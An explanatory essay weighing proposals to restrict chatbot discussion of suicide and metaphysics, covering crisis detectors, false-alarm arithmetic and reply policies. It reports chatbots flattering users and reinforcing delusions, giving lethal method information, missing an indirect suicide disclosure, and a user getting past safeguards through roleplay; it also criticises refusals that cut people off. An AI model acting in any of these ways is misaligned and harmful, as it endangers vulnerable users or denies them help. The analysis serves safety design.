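# Restricting what chatbots say about mental health crises and metaphysical questions: design options and trade-offs

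## What experts want chatbots to avoid, and why

People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for everyday tasks, but also to talk about suicidal thoughts. Since 2025 a number of clinicians and researchers have argued that developers should keep chatbots from discussing certain subjects, chiefly suicide and self-harm. Some would also restrict discussion of death, and a few would add metaphysics, the part of philosophy concerned with what exists and what a mind is. That would include whether the chatbot itself is conscious, meaning whether it has subjective experience.

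Ziv Ben-Zion, who studies the brain and trauma at the University of Haifa, made an early proposal for four safeguards in *Why we need mandatory safeguards for emotionally responsive AI*, a one-page comment published in *Nature* on 3 July 2025. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, summarised them in a podcast interview reported by Pharmaceutical Technology. A chatbot should keep reminding its user that it is not human, flag language that points to psychological distress, and observe conversational boundaries, which Morrin described as no emotional intimacy and no discussion of "certain risky topics like suicide". Companies should also bring in clinicians, ethicists and specialists in how people use AI to audit their systems for unsafe behaviour.

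Accounts of the boundaries differ on metaphysics. Morrin's summary leaves it out, some others list "metaphysics" among the barred subjects, and still others list the narrower "metaphysical dependency". A ban on metaphysics would stop a student from asking about free will, while a ban on metaphysical dependency would presumably affect only someone who had come to rely on the chatbot as a source of cosmic truth. In an interview with Calcalist, *No one knows what’s going on between me and my ChatGPT*, Ben-Zion's examples were suicide, counselling and romance, and philosophy did not come up. That fits the narrower reading better, though it doesn't settle the matter.

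He said that if a user brings up suicide, the chatbot should "immediately stop the conversation and refer them to a professional". This combines a refusal (a reply that declines to engage with what the user said) with a referral (pointing or connecting the user to human help), and it ends the conversation as well as declining the request. He also raised, as a theoretical possibility, a chatbot that ends the exchange at any prompt related to psychological counselling.

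Eight weeks after Ben-Zion's article, *Nature* published a reply from Fisher (2025) in its correspondence pages, titled *Emotional AI is here — let's shape it, not shun it*. Their positions may be closer than that title suggests, since Ben-Zion told Calcalist that emotional-support tools "could be amazing" with proper supervision and a real person behind the scenes.

Other researchers have drawn up lists of their own. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, a commentary for the website Tech Policy Press, named six restrictions:

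- a time limit on each conversation
- a daily cap on interactions
- no memory of past chats
- regular reminders that the chatbot is not a therapist, a person or a friend
- no simulated empathy
- topic restrictions that "block or redirect" risky content

The experts give self-harm and violent acts as examples of risky content, but not metaphysics. They call the whole list a partial solution because frustrated users may find workarounds or switch to a provider with no safeguards.

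William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University, Jared Moore of Stanford and two co-authors took a different approach in *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a one-page Stanford brief for US policymakers. They had run tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots and analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They found that chatbots respond unreliably to people in crisis, encourage delusional thinking and flatter users with grandiose claims, and that the chatbots' conversational tactics may lead to excessive use. Users experiencing delusions also commonly bonded with the chatbot and came to believe it was sentient.

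None of their nine recommendations bans a topic. Five deal with outside testing, reporting and the legal separation of therapeutic products from general ones. The other four concern conduct: less flattery, effective transfer of users in crisis to appropriate resources, no posing as a licensed therapist, and a requirement that chatbots "clearly affirm they are not sentient" and form no relationships with users. The sentience rule covers only what a chatbot says about itself, so it could still discuss theories of consciousness as long as it denied being conscious.

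### What "suicide" and "metaphysics" cover

A rule about suicide has to handle at least four kinds of message. The first is a disclosure, which here means a user revealing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other acute distress. The second is a request for a means of harm. The third is a request for general information, such as a parent asking about warning signs or a student asking for the suicide rate in Japan. The fourth is ordinary conversation, since much talk about death comes from users who are, for example, planning a funeral or mentioning a father who died in the spring.

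Only when users ask about suicide methods are they seeking something dangerous in itself. A psychologist interviewed in Psychiatric Times (2025) said that, at a minimum, chatbots should never advise on methods, because reducing access to a person's preferred method is among the most effective forms of suicide prevention. Suicidal people often don't realise that the feeling is likely to ease within days or even hours, so a delay can save a life. This is a strong reason to withhold information about methods, but it has little bearing on how a chatbot should respond when someone discloses suicidal thoughts, since there may be nothing to withhold.

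The evidence review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* distinguishes between two failures. McBain and colleagues collected 9,000 standardised responses and showed that commercial chatbots can give information that makes a suicide attempt more lethal. Pichowicz and colleagues showed that chatbots do not adequately direct people in crisis to help. A developer could fix the first problem completely without fixing the second.

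Clinicians divide disclosures further. They worked through 72 initial scenarios and 11 rounds of review to develop *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a set of criteria for judging how chatbots talk to adolescents. The criteria separate suicidal ideation (thinking about suicide) from intent, preparation and attempt, and all of these from self-injury without suicidal intent. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for the ethics of humanlike AI, distinguishes acute risk from a sustained burden. A system that stopped at the word "suicide" would treat the two alike. Under this framework, a chatbot should respond to acute risk by interrupting the flow of conversation, stating the urgency plainly and giving emergency contacts. Someone who has lived with distress for years should get non-judgemental support, with "no default crisis routing".

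"Metaphysics" is an even looser term. It covers general philosophical questions, such as whether time is real or anything survives death, and questions about the chatbot's own nature, such as whether it is conscious or minds when the user closes the window. It could also cover talk of awakening or cosmic mission, in which a user comes to believe that the chatbot has revealed the hidden structure of reality or chosen them for a task. These categories overlap with those on the mental health side, as when a grieving widow asks whether the dead still exist somewhere.

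Clinicians worry mainly about users who believe they have had an awakening or been given a mission. Morrin, who co-wrote *Delusions by design?*, a paper on how everyday AI might fuel psychosis, told Pharmaceutical Technology that the reported cases had three themes: a metaphysical awakening to the true nature of reality, contact with a sentient and all-knowing AI, and intense attachment to the chatbot. He cautioned that the reports showed delusions but none of the other hallmark symptoms of psychosis, that nobody had yet studied the phenomenon comprehensively, and that hospitals were not seeing a surge. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how risk builds up over long chatbot use, also describes users who report "spiritual awakening" experiences that medicine does not class as mental illness but that can still be profound and destabilising.

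Concern about the chatbot's own consciousness can also be political. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that his central worry was that people would believe in conscious AI so strongly that they would campaign for its rights and citizenship. This worry would apply even to users in perfect mental health.

### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional or mental health support range from a tenth to two-thirds, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that about 10% of Americans use chatbots for advice or emotional support. The Stanford one-pager cites two surveys. In a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, 24% had used language models for mental health purposes. In a separate survey, 49% of people with self-reported mental health problems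 had used chatbots for support.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) gives a figure of three in ten for adults, from a Bipartisan Policy Center survey that counted digital tools generally, and as many as one in five for teenagers and young adults, from a 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Pillay's *We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands* reports that two-thirds of people who already use AI regularly seek emotional support or advice on sensitive personal matters from it at least once a month. For US adults in general, a reasonable estimate is between one in ten and three in ten.

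Companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, have younger users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites an estimate by the non-profit Common Sense Media that 52% of US teenagers interact with them at least a few times a month. That figure includes teenagers who use them only for fun.

### The arguments for restriction

**Training and accountability.** Psychologists and psychiatrists train for years, and new drugs go through clinical trials. Ben-Zion complained to Calcalist that nobody has tested chatbots comparably and nobody is accountable for them. Companies disclaim clinical competence in small print, but people use the chatbots as therapists anyway. A therapist who learns that a teenager has suicidal thoughts talks to the parents, whereas no adult finds out if the teenager tells only a chatbot. The founder of the Center for AI and Digital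 Policy similarly wrote in *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that no responsible society would let unlicensed therapists counsel children in secret. Some chatbots are presented as therapists, such as the Character.AI character called "Licensed trauma therapist" that the Stanford one-pager mentions.

Sophie Rottenberg's case illustrates such secrecy. She was 29, had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington, and died by suicide in early February 2025. NPR reported that her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how ill she was. She had confided in ChatGPT, set up as a therapist named Harry, over nearly 1,800 pages of conversations. ChatGPT did recommend 988, the US suicide and crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her from opening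 up to other people. We cannot tell from one case whether a chatbot that ended such conversations would have led her to turn to someone else or left her with no one to confide in.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person with intent to die needs a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk. This supports better referrals, and the concern about accountability supports little more. Friends and relatives have no licence either, and nobody advises them to hang up when a suicidal person calls. In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society note that most people use AI outside clinics, where rules on therapy hardly apply. They therefore want duties to apply to the conversation itself, however the product is labelled.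 These include live routing to local crisis lines and a record, open to independent reviewers, of when the system detected a risk and what it tried.

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Ben-Zion described it as a mechanism of appeasement and said that a therapist would tell a deluded patient that something is untrue, whereas a chatbot tends to reinforce the belief and keep the person talking. He said a chatbot can also agree with a depressed person's belief that there is no reason to go on living. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor called agreeableness the main design feature behind AI-fuelled delusions, and Morrin described a feedback loop that may deepen and sustain them. According to the policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, safeguards degrade over long conversations,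 just when users are most vulnerable.

Chatbots may plausibly reinforce delusions by agreeing too much, but this is a poor reason to ban subjects, because a chatbot can agree too much about anything. Allan Brooks, whose story Singh and Garofalo retell, spent three weeks certain that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. The problem was that the chatbot agreed with him, and no list of forbidden topics includes mathematics. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary that compares these cases with older delusions about media, proposes instead that chatbots acknowledge the emotion, avoid endorsing the improbable belief, and offer a neutral alternative.

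Some experts want chatbots to avoid simulating feeling, because people respond to a program that talks kindly as though it cared. Researchers noticed this in the 1960s with an early chatbot named ELIZA, and Dignum and colleagues use the term "ELIZA effect" for the ease with which people confide in a machine that simulates empathy without judgement. They stress that everyone is vulnerable at some stage of life, though the most vulnerable feel the effects most. Falk Gerrik Verhees, a psychiatrist at Dresden University Hospital quoted by TU Dresden (2025), argued that language shapes mental health and that AI characters use it to simulate trust and connection. The extent of the harm is less certain. *Tool or Companion?* lists simulated empathy, overvalidation and anthropomorphism (reading human qualities into a thing) among the routes to harm, but presents part of its account as hypotheses that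 still need testing.

The safeguard that Ben-Zion put first, reminding users that the chatbot is not human, tells most people something they already know. He said himself that users, if asked, will answer that of course they are talking to AI, "and yet, when we chat with bots, there are moments when we forget". A reminder might still help at the right moment, which is presumably why Singh and Garofalo want frequent reminders during a conversation instead of a single notice at the start. But if warmth and apparent personhood cause the harm, the remedy is to change how the chatbot talks, and banning the word "death" would not make a companion chatbot less flirtatious.

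OpenAI reported in autumn 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations in any given week that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR applied that share to ChatGPT's reported 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week. The estimate is rough because the share may have changed and the indicators are OpenAI's own. If replies went badly wrong for only one in a thousand of these people, a purely illustrative rate, that would be 1,350 people every week.

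In MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health drew a different conclusion from a similar figure, arguing that among so many people some will die by suicide, as some patients in outpatient therapy do, and that what matters is whether chatbots make things better or worse. The number of users doesn't settle this, because it multiplies both the harm from bad replies and the harm from turning away people whom a fuller reply would have helped. The research literature is also divided: *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a scoping review, found that crisis handling was the most frequent concern, raised in 20 articles, while other authors argued that such systems could reduce suicidal thoughts.

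### How developers set what a chatbot says

A developer can put a restriction in three main places. The first is the model itself. After the model has learned from general text, the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad replies, until it tends to answer in a certain way in every product that uses it. The second is the system instructions (also called a system prompt), which are text that the company running a product places ahead of the user's messages. They are easy to rewrite, and two apps can run the same model under opposite rules, but the model may follow them imperfectly. The third is a separate filter, a second program that reads the user's message, the reply or both, and can block the reply, replace it or attach a warning. A filter can catch problems that the model's training missed, but it also makes mistakes.

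Ben-Zion was already helping to build a filter, SHIELD, when his *Nature* article came out. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIELD as a language model with a system prompt for supervising another chatbot. It checks for over-attachment, boundary violations, harmful roleplay, manipulation and encouragement of social isolation. For each exchange, it returns either a marker meaning that no intervention is necessary or a short warning. A warning is much milder than ending the conversation, and SHIELD monitors the chatbot's conduct more than the user's choice of subject.

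The team put 100 invented prompts to five models, and a psychotherapist on the team judged 64 of the 498 usable conversations inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of those 64 but also flagged 22 acceptable conversations, so more than a third of its warnings were false positives. When its instructions fully defined each risk, problem content fell from 12.9% of conversations to 5.2%, and SHIELD intervened wrongly in 4.6% of cases. When the instructions only named the risks, problem content fell to 9.0%, with 2.4% wrong interventions. When the team swapped in Llama Guard 4, a model built for safety filtering, it detected none of the inappropriate content. Every test conversation was a single exchange, whereas the attachments SHIELD is supposed to interrupt can take weeks to form.

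## How a chatbot detects a crisis

A chatbot can follow a rule about crises only if some part of the system detects when a conversation involves one. A crisis here means a state in which a person may soon come to serious harm through suicide, self-harm, psychosis or violence. To detect one, a program reads some text and gives it a score or a label. If the score passes a threshold, the system responds, for example by showing a hotline number.

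Developers have not always looked for signs of a crisis. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, while some users were losing touch with reality in conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

### How much of the conversation the system reads

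The simplest detectors read one message at a time. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that every developer it compared has at least this kind of filter. It works for "I want to die" but not for "I've decided, and I feel calm about it", which could be about a new job or about suicide, depending on the earlier messages.

Reading the whole conversation helps a chatbot detect a crisis, but its safeguards can fail when the conversation is long. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

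Some warning signs appear only across separate conversations. On Monday, a user might talk about wanting to die, and on Thursday ask a practical question that seems innocent on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of risk. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In hard test cases that spanned several conversations, safe replies about suicide and self-harm increased by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so we can't tell how many replies were still unsafe. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. A mistaken note that a user is suicidal could affect later conversations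 for as long as OpenAI keeps it.

The best predictors of suicide are past attempts and past self-injury, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, and most chatbots have no access to either. This is a good reason for a chatbot to read a user's earlier messages. The main reason not to is that users expect privacy when they confide in a chatbot.

### Keyword lists, classifiers and the chatbot itself

The crudest way to detect a crisis is to search each message for keywords or phrases on a fixed list. This method is fast and easy to check, but it will flag a question about the film *Suicide Squad* and miss a person who writes that their family would be better off without them.

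A classifier is a separate model trained on examples to recognize text that signals risk, so it can detect phrases that nobody put on a list. Anthropic runs a small one on conversations in its Claude.ai app, which shows a banner with links to crisis services when the classifier flags a conversation. OpenAI uses classifiers on text, images and audio, and a router can move a sensitive conversation to a model the company considers safer.

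The chatbot can also detect a crisis itself. It already has access to the conversation, and a model that can hold a conversation can usually identify what it is about. But its training encourages it to answer whatever the user asks, which can interfere with detection.

Ash, a mental health app from Slingshot AI, combines a classifier with a chatbot trained to recognise risk. The classifier first uses a fast model to convert the user's text into numbers that represent its meaning and flag anything that might indicate a crisis. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages to rule out false positives. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

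In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Several of them work for Slingshot, and the users had all agreed to share their data for research, so neither the auditors nor the sample was neutral. They used another language model to look for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged and the classifier had not. The psychologists confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 cases. The model and the classifier had both flagged 456 other conversations, so even if all of those were genuine, the classifier missed about 15% of the cases.

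The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations. Neither layer did so in the other three, which were all about self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the chatbot calmed the user down without mentioning a hotline, and the user left feedback that the urge had gone away. The audit still counts this conversation as a failure, which is fair for a test of whether the safeguards fired, though the user may still have been helped.

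### Sorting messages into categories

Some detectors give a single risk score, while others assign a category. Categories are useful because a panic attack and a suicide plan call for different replies. But someone has to define the boundaries between categories, and experts often disagree about them.

For *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) collected 239,606 user messages from 12 public mental health datasets and drew 206 at random. Four experts, with backgrounds in psychology, mental health and lived experience, gave each message one of seven labels: suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, risk-taking behaviour, or no crisis. Three language models each labelled the same messages three times.

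The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of experts averaged 0.553. The average agreement between a model and the experts was 0.645 for gpt-4o-mini, 0.631 for gpt-5-nano and 0.581 for Llama 4 Scout. An expert and gpt-4o-mini chose the same label 74% of the time, compared with 66% for two experts.

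Gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with one another, but kappa can't show whether it missed the cases that mattered most. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis in 49.6% of cases. The rate between the experts and the model was similar, at 42.4%. Risk-taking behaviour caused similar disagreement, though the experts and the model rarely mixed up the other categories. A developer who wants to detect anxiety crises therefore has to settle what clinically counts as one before working on how to detect it.

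Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues then had gpt-4o-mini label a larger set of 2,044 messages. It labeled 60.2% as no crisis and 18.6% as suicidal ideation. The researchers write that this distribution mirrors real-world prevalence. That may be roughly true of mental health forums, but crises are far rarer in messages to a general chatbot.

### What detectors misread

**Indirect questions** cause some of the worst failures. One user in *Between Help and Harm* had drafted a farewell letter and wanted a checklist of what else to do before they were gone. When the researchers used gpt-4o-mini as a classifier, it labelled this message suicidal ideation, but as a chatbot it replied with a checklist for leaving a job that included an exit interview. In this case, the model detected the danger only when instructed to look for it, which seems to me the study's best evidence for running a separate detector.

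The team also collected 30,660 replies from five models and had gpt-4o-mini grade them. The share rated harmful ranged from 0.26% for gpt-5-nano to 2.79% for grok-4-fast. For messages about self-harm, grok-4-fast's share was 17.5%. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may well do better, but all five had trouble with indirect questions.

**Fiction and roleplay** can cause false alarms, as when a novelist is working on a suicide scene, and missed crises, as when a person in real danger presents their own situation as a story. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by using roleplay and claiming to be a student doing research. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), a paper on detecting suicide risk in Reddit posts, lists quotation, sarcasm and talk about another person as further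 complications.

Anthropic largely avoids the problem by flagging these cases on purpose. Under its protocol for suicide and self-harm, the detector should pick up fiction with significant themes of suicide. It should also pick up users who want to help someone else, since crisis resources may be useful to them too. This is reasonable when detection only triggers a banner, but it would be a bad idea if detection ended the conversation.

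**Slang and private codes** get past a detector that depends on familiar wording. One Ash user had explained a personal code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not trigger, but the chatbot interpreted the messages correctly and gave crisis resources.

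**Languages other than English** have had much less study. Ben-Zion's team tested SHIELD only in English, and Saltz and Leibowicz focus on English and the United States, although by their figures 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) is a benchmark for suicide risk in Chinese group chats. Its creators will share the data only with accredited mental health and suicide-prevention research institutions, so chatbot developers may not be able to use it.

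**Delusions** are probably the hardest to detect, because there may be no alarming message. Allan Brooks, for example, spent his three weeks talking about mathematics. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT might have taken this for play and strengthened the belief by asking curious questions.

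Reading earlier conversations could help here, but OpenAI's safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not delusions. Ordinary memory can make matters worse, since a chatbot that stores a false belief from one conversation can build on it in the next. Stamatis and colleagues say their audit method would need new instructions for the judge and new checks by clinicians before anyone could use it for delusions or mania.

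### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added to get a total.

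The shares of messages are even smaller, at 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% for psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that these figures might change materially, but its May 2026 update on sensitive conversations gives no new estimates.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and that 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are in crisis. A detector that catches 95% of the crises and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would correctly flag 1,425 people and miss 75. It would also wrongly flag 9,985 of the other 998,500 users, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. The table shows how that proportion changes with the false-flag rate or the share of users in crisis.

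| Users in crisis | False-flag rate | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 1,425 | 999 | 59% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

Catching the 75 missed people would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 12.5% to 13%, whereas cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would raise it to 59%. But a stricter detector usually misses more crises. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

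For example, psychologists read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1%). The judge had flagged all six and five others, so 54.5% of its flags were right. With only six cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. If such content had appeared in 0.15% of conversations, only about 15% of the judge's flags would have been right. A detector that works well in a mental health app could therefore raise mostly false alarms in a general chatbot.

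False alarms also inflate estimates of prevalence. A company that counted flags from the detector in the table's top row would estimate that 1.14% of users are in crisis, more than seven times the true share.

False positives also take up reviewers' time. Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times on each conversation. At first, they sent psychologists every conversation that the judge flagged at least once and the classifier missed. This produced more false positives than the psychologists could keep up with, so for the second half of the audit the team required three flags out of four. The change was probably safe, because the team had found no at-risk user who went without crisis resources in the 318 earlier conversations with only one or two flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that also cannot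 keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

### Choosing a threshold

A more principled way to set the threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a user is in crisis, C_fp the cost of a needless intervention (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of a missed crisis (a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, because the intervention is needless only if there is no crisis. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Acting is the cheaper choice when

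p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose, again for illustration, a missed crisis does 200 units of harm. If a needless hotline message does 1 unit of harm by annoying the user, the threshold for showing it is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If needlessly locking the user out of the chatbot does 50 units of harm, the threshold for a lockout is 50/250, or 20%.

In the first row of the table, a flagged user has a 12.5% chance of being in crisis, which is enough to justify showing a hotline number but not locking the user out. With the lower false-flag rate, the chance is 59%, which would justify either. A user the system has no information about has a 0.15% chance, which is below even the hotline threshold, so putting a hotline number under every reply wouldn't be worthwhile. Gentle and drastic responses need different thresholds, and a developer who uses one threshold for both will either offer the hotline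 too rarely or lock out too many people.

The formula makes the strong assumption that acting averts the harm. If a line mentioning a hotline averts only a tenth of it, acting in a real crisis prevents 20 units of harm instead of 200, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 4.8%. For a lockout that averts a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises from 20% to about 71%. If a lockout leaves a suicidal person worse off, no probability is high enough to justify it. Saltz and Leibowicz write that a system which cuts off a conversation, and so abandons a user in crisis, may itself do harm. Ben-Zion's proposal to stop the conversation as soon as a user brings up suicide therefore depends on evidence that stopping helps, which better detection can't provide.

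It is also hard to know p. A classifier's score may fall between 0 and 1 without being a probability. If 40% of its training examples were crises, for instance, its scores will tend to be too high on ordinary conversations unless the developer corrects them.

Clinicians face a similar problem. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. People can also move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation, so a risk score may be out of date after ten minutes. Some clinicians doubt that anyone should assign risk levels at all, because someone labelled "low-risk" may act on suicidal thoughts soon afterwards, and unnecessary treatment may harm someone who has recovered but is still labelled "high-risk".

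### Watching for trouble before a crisis

Some researchers prefer to intervene before a crisis develops. SHIELD, for example, checks a companion chatbot's replies for unhealthy patterns such as over-attachment. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that its warnings don't include a confidence level, so a developer can't reserve stronger responses for more certain cases.

SHIELD would also have the base-rate problem. The team wrote many of its test prompts to provoke bad replies, so problems were probably more common in the tests than in ordinary use. If only 1% of ordinary conversations were inappropriate, about one warning in ten would be correct.

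*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes EmoGuard, a monitoring program that focuses more on the user. It sits between the user and a character chatbot like those on Character.AI. After every three turns, one module checks the user's messages for distress, another checks them for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where to take the conversation. A manager module combines their output into advice for the chatbot, which can then change its replies without interrupting the user with a warning.

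In a test of EmoGuard, GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis. The simulated patients filled in standard clinical questionnaires before and after chatting with popular chatbot characters. Their condition got worse in more than 34.4% of the simulations without EmoGuard, and significantly less often with it.

The 34.4% figure shouldn't be applied to real people, because another program was steering the conversations towards sensitive subjects and the simulated patients consulted the chat history when they filled in the second questionnaire. The depression questionnaire also asks about symptoms over the past two weeks, which a language model hasn't lived through. Still, checking every few turns could let a monitor detect a trend that no single message would reveal.

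## Possible replies to a person in crisis

A developer has to decide in advance what users will see when the system detects a possible crisis. The options range from ending the chat to continuing it under a clinician protocol, meaning written instructions from mental health professionals for each level of concern.

Suppose a user writes, "Since the divorce I keep thinking I don't want to be alive any more. I haven't told anyone else." The user mentions no method and asks for nothing, so the chatbot has no dangerous information to withhold. The table gives invented replies under four policies.

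| Policy | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't discuss this topic. Is there something else I can help with?" |
| Fixed hotline message | "If you are thinking about suicide, help is available. In the US, call or text 988 at any hour." |
| Redirection with sympathy | "I'm so sorry, that sounds very painful. This is something a trained counsellor can help with better than I can. In the US you can call or text 988 now. Is there a friend you could ring tonight?" |
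| Clinician protocol | "I'm glad you told me. I'm an AI, and I'd like a person to know about this too, but we can keep talking. Are you thinking about suicide, and do you feel you might act on it today? If so, please call or text 988 now, and I'll help you work out what to say." |

The last two replies both give a hotline number and have a similar tone. But the redirection ends once it has referred the user elsewhere, while the protocol's next step depends on the user's answer.

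### From closing the chat to carrying on

Ending or locking the conversation is the most restrictive policy, and the one Ben-Zion proposed for any mention of suicide. When a detector flagged a message, the user would see a notice, perhaps with a hotline number, and could no longer send messages. This prevents any later mistakes in that conversation, which matters because safeguards can weaken in long chats. But the user can open another app within seconds, and the system can no longer detect whether the danger is growing. The policy also cuts off people who have just confided a secret for the first time.

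Anthropic's Claude can already end a chat, which is the mechanism Ben-Zion asked for. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* describes this as an extreme measure for rare cases, which Anthropic developed while exploring whether its models might have welfare to protect. When Anthropic introduced the feature in August 2025, it instructed Claude not to use it if a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

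A flat refusal declines to discuss the subject but leaves the chat open. It usually comes from a filter or from training that treats suicide as a forbidden category. In examples that Saltz and Leibowicz collected in early 2026, one chatbot answered a question about means of suicide with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" and a link to a suicide-prevention association. That is a tolerable answer to a request for means, but it would be a poor one for the divorced user, who made no request. In *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, a September 2025 interview in the Harvard Gazette, Harvard Medical School health economist Ryan McBain objected to replies like "I can't engage with you about that". He doesn't think chatbots should penalise people for sharing an emotional state.

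A fixed hotline message at least gives the user a number to call. Clinicians can check the wording once, the developer can adapt the number to each country, and the model cannot change the text. But everyone gets the same message, including people who have already called the hotline or are afraid to. McBain and colleagues, whom Saltz and Leibowicz quote, call such replies "hard stops." They accept that the referral may help, but suggest that cutting the exchange short may also waste an opportunity.

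Redirection with sympathy is a gentler version of the hard stop. For someone who reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, McBain suggests that the chatbot say this sounds really difficult, recommend a mental health expert and give the hotline number. This reply avoids the coldness of a refusal and the risks of amateur counselling. But it doesn't establish how urgent the situation is, so a person in danger tonight and a person who has had such thoughts for years get the same referral.

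Safe completion is useful when a message mixes dangerous and harmless requests. Suppose the divorced user had also asked for a means of harm and for advice on how to tell a sister about the crisis. Using safe completion, the chatbot would withhold the means, help the user work out what to tell the sister, and continue the conversation. OpenAI describes its version as refusing the unsafe parts of a request and responding cautiously where the model can do so safely.

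OpenAI introduced this kind of training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier safety training taught models to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The newer training scores the reply instead. It penalises replies that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and rewards the rest according to how helpful they are. A refusal that offers a useful alternative therefore scores better than a bare refusal, and a safe partial answer may score better still.

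The model has to judge which part is dangerous, and several answers that each seem harmless can be dangerous together. McBain gives the example of a user who discloses suicidal thoughts and then asks increasingly specific questions about means. He wants the sequence to trigger a different kind of response than any one of the questions would. For the original message from the divorced user, safe completion gives little guidance beyond "keep talking", because there is no dangerous part to remove.

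A clinician protocol must specify how the chatbot continues the conversation. A disclosure triggers the protocol, and the user's answers move the conversation between levels. The user might see a direct question about suicide, a breathing exercise, an offer to help draft a text to a friend, or an insistent referral. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that dialectical behaviour therapy, which has some of the strongest evidence for reducing both suicide attempts and self-injury, teaches people who self-injure without suicidal intent other ways to cope with intense feelings, while people with suicidal thoughts may need more intensive safety planning.

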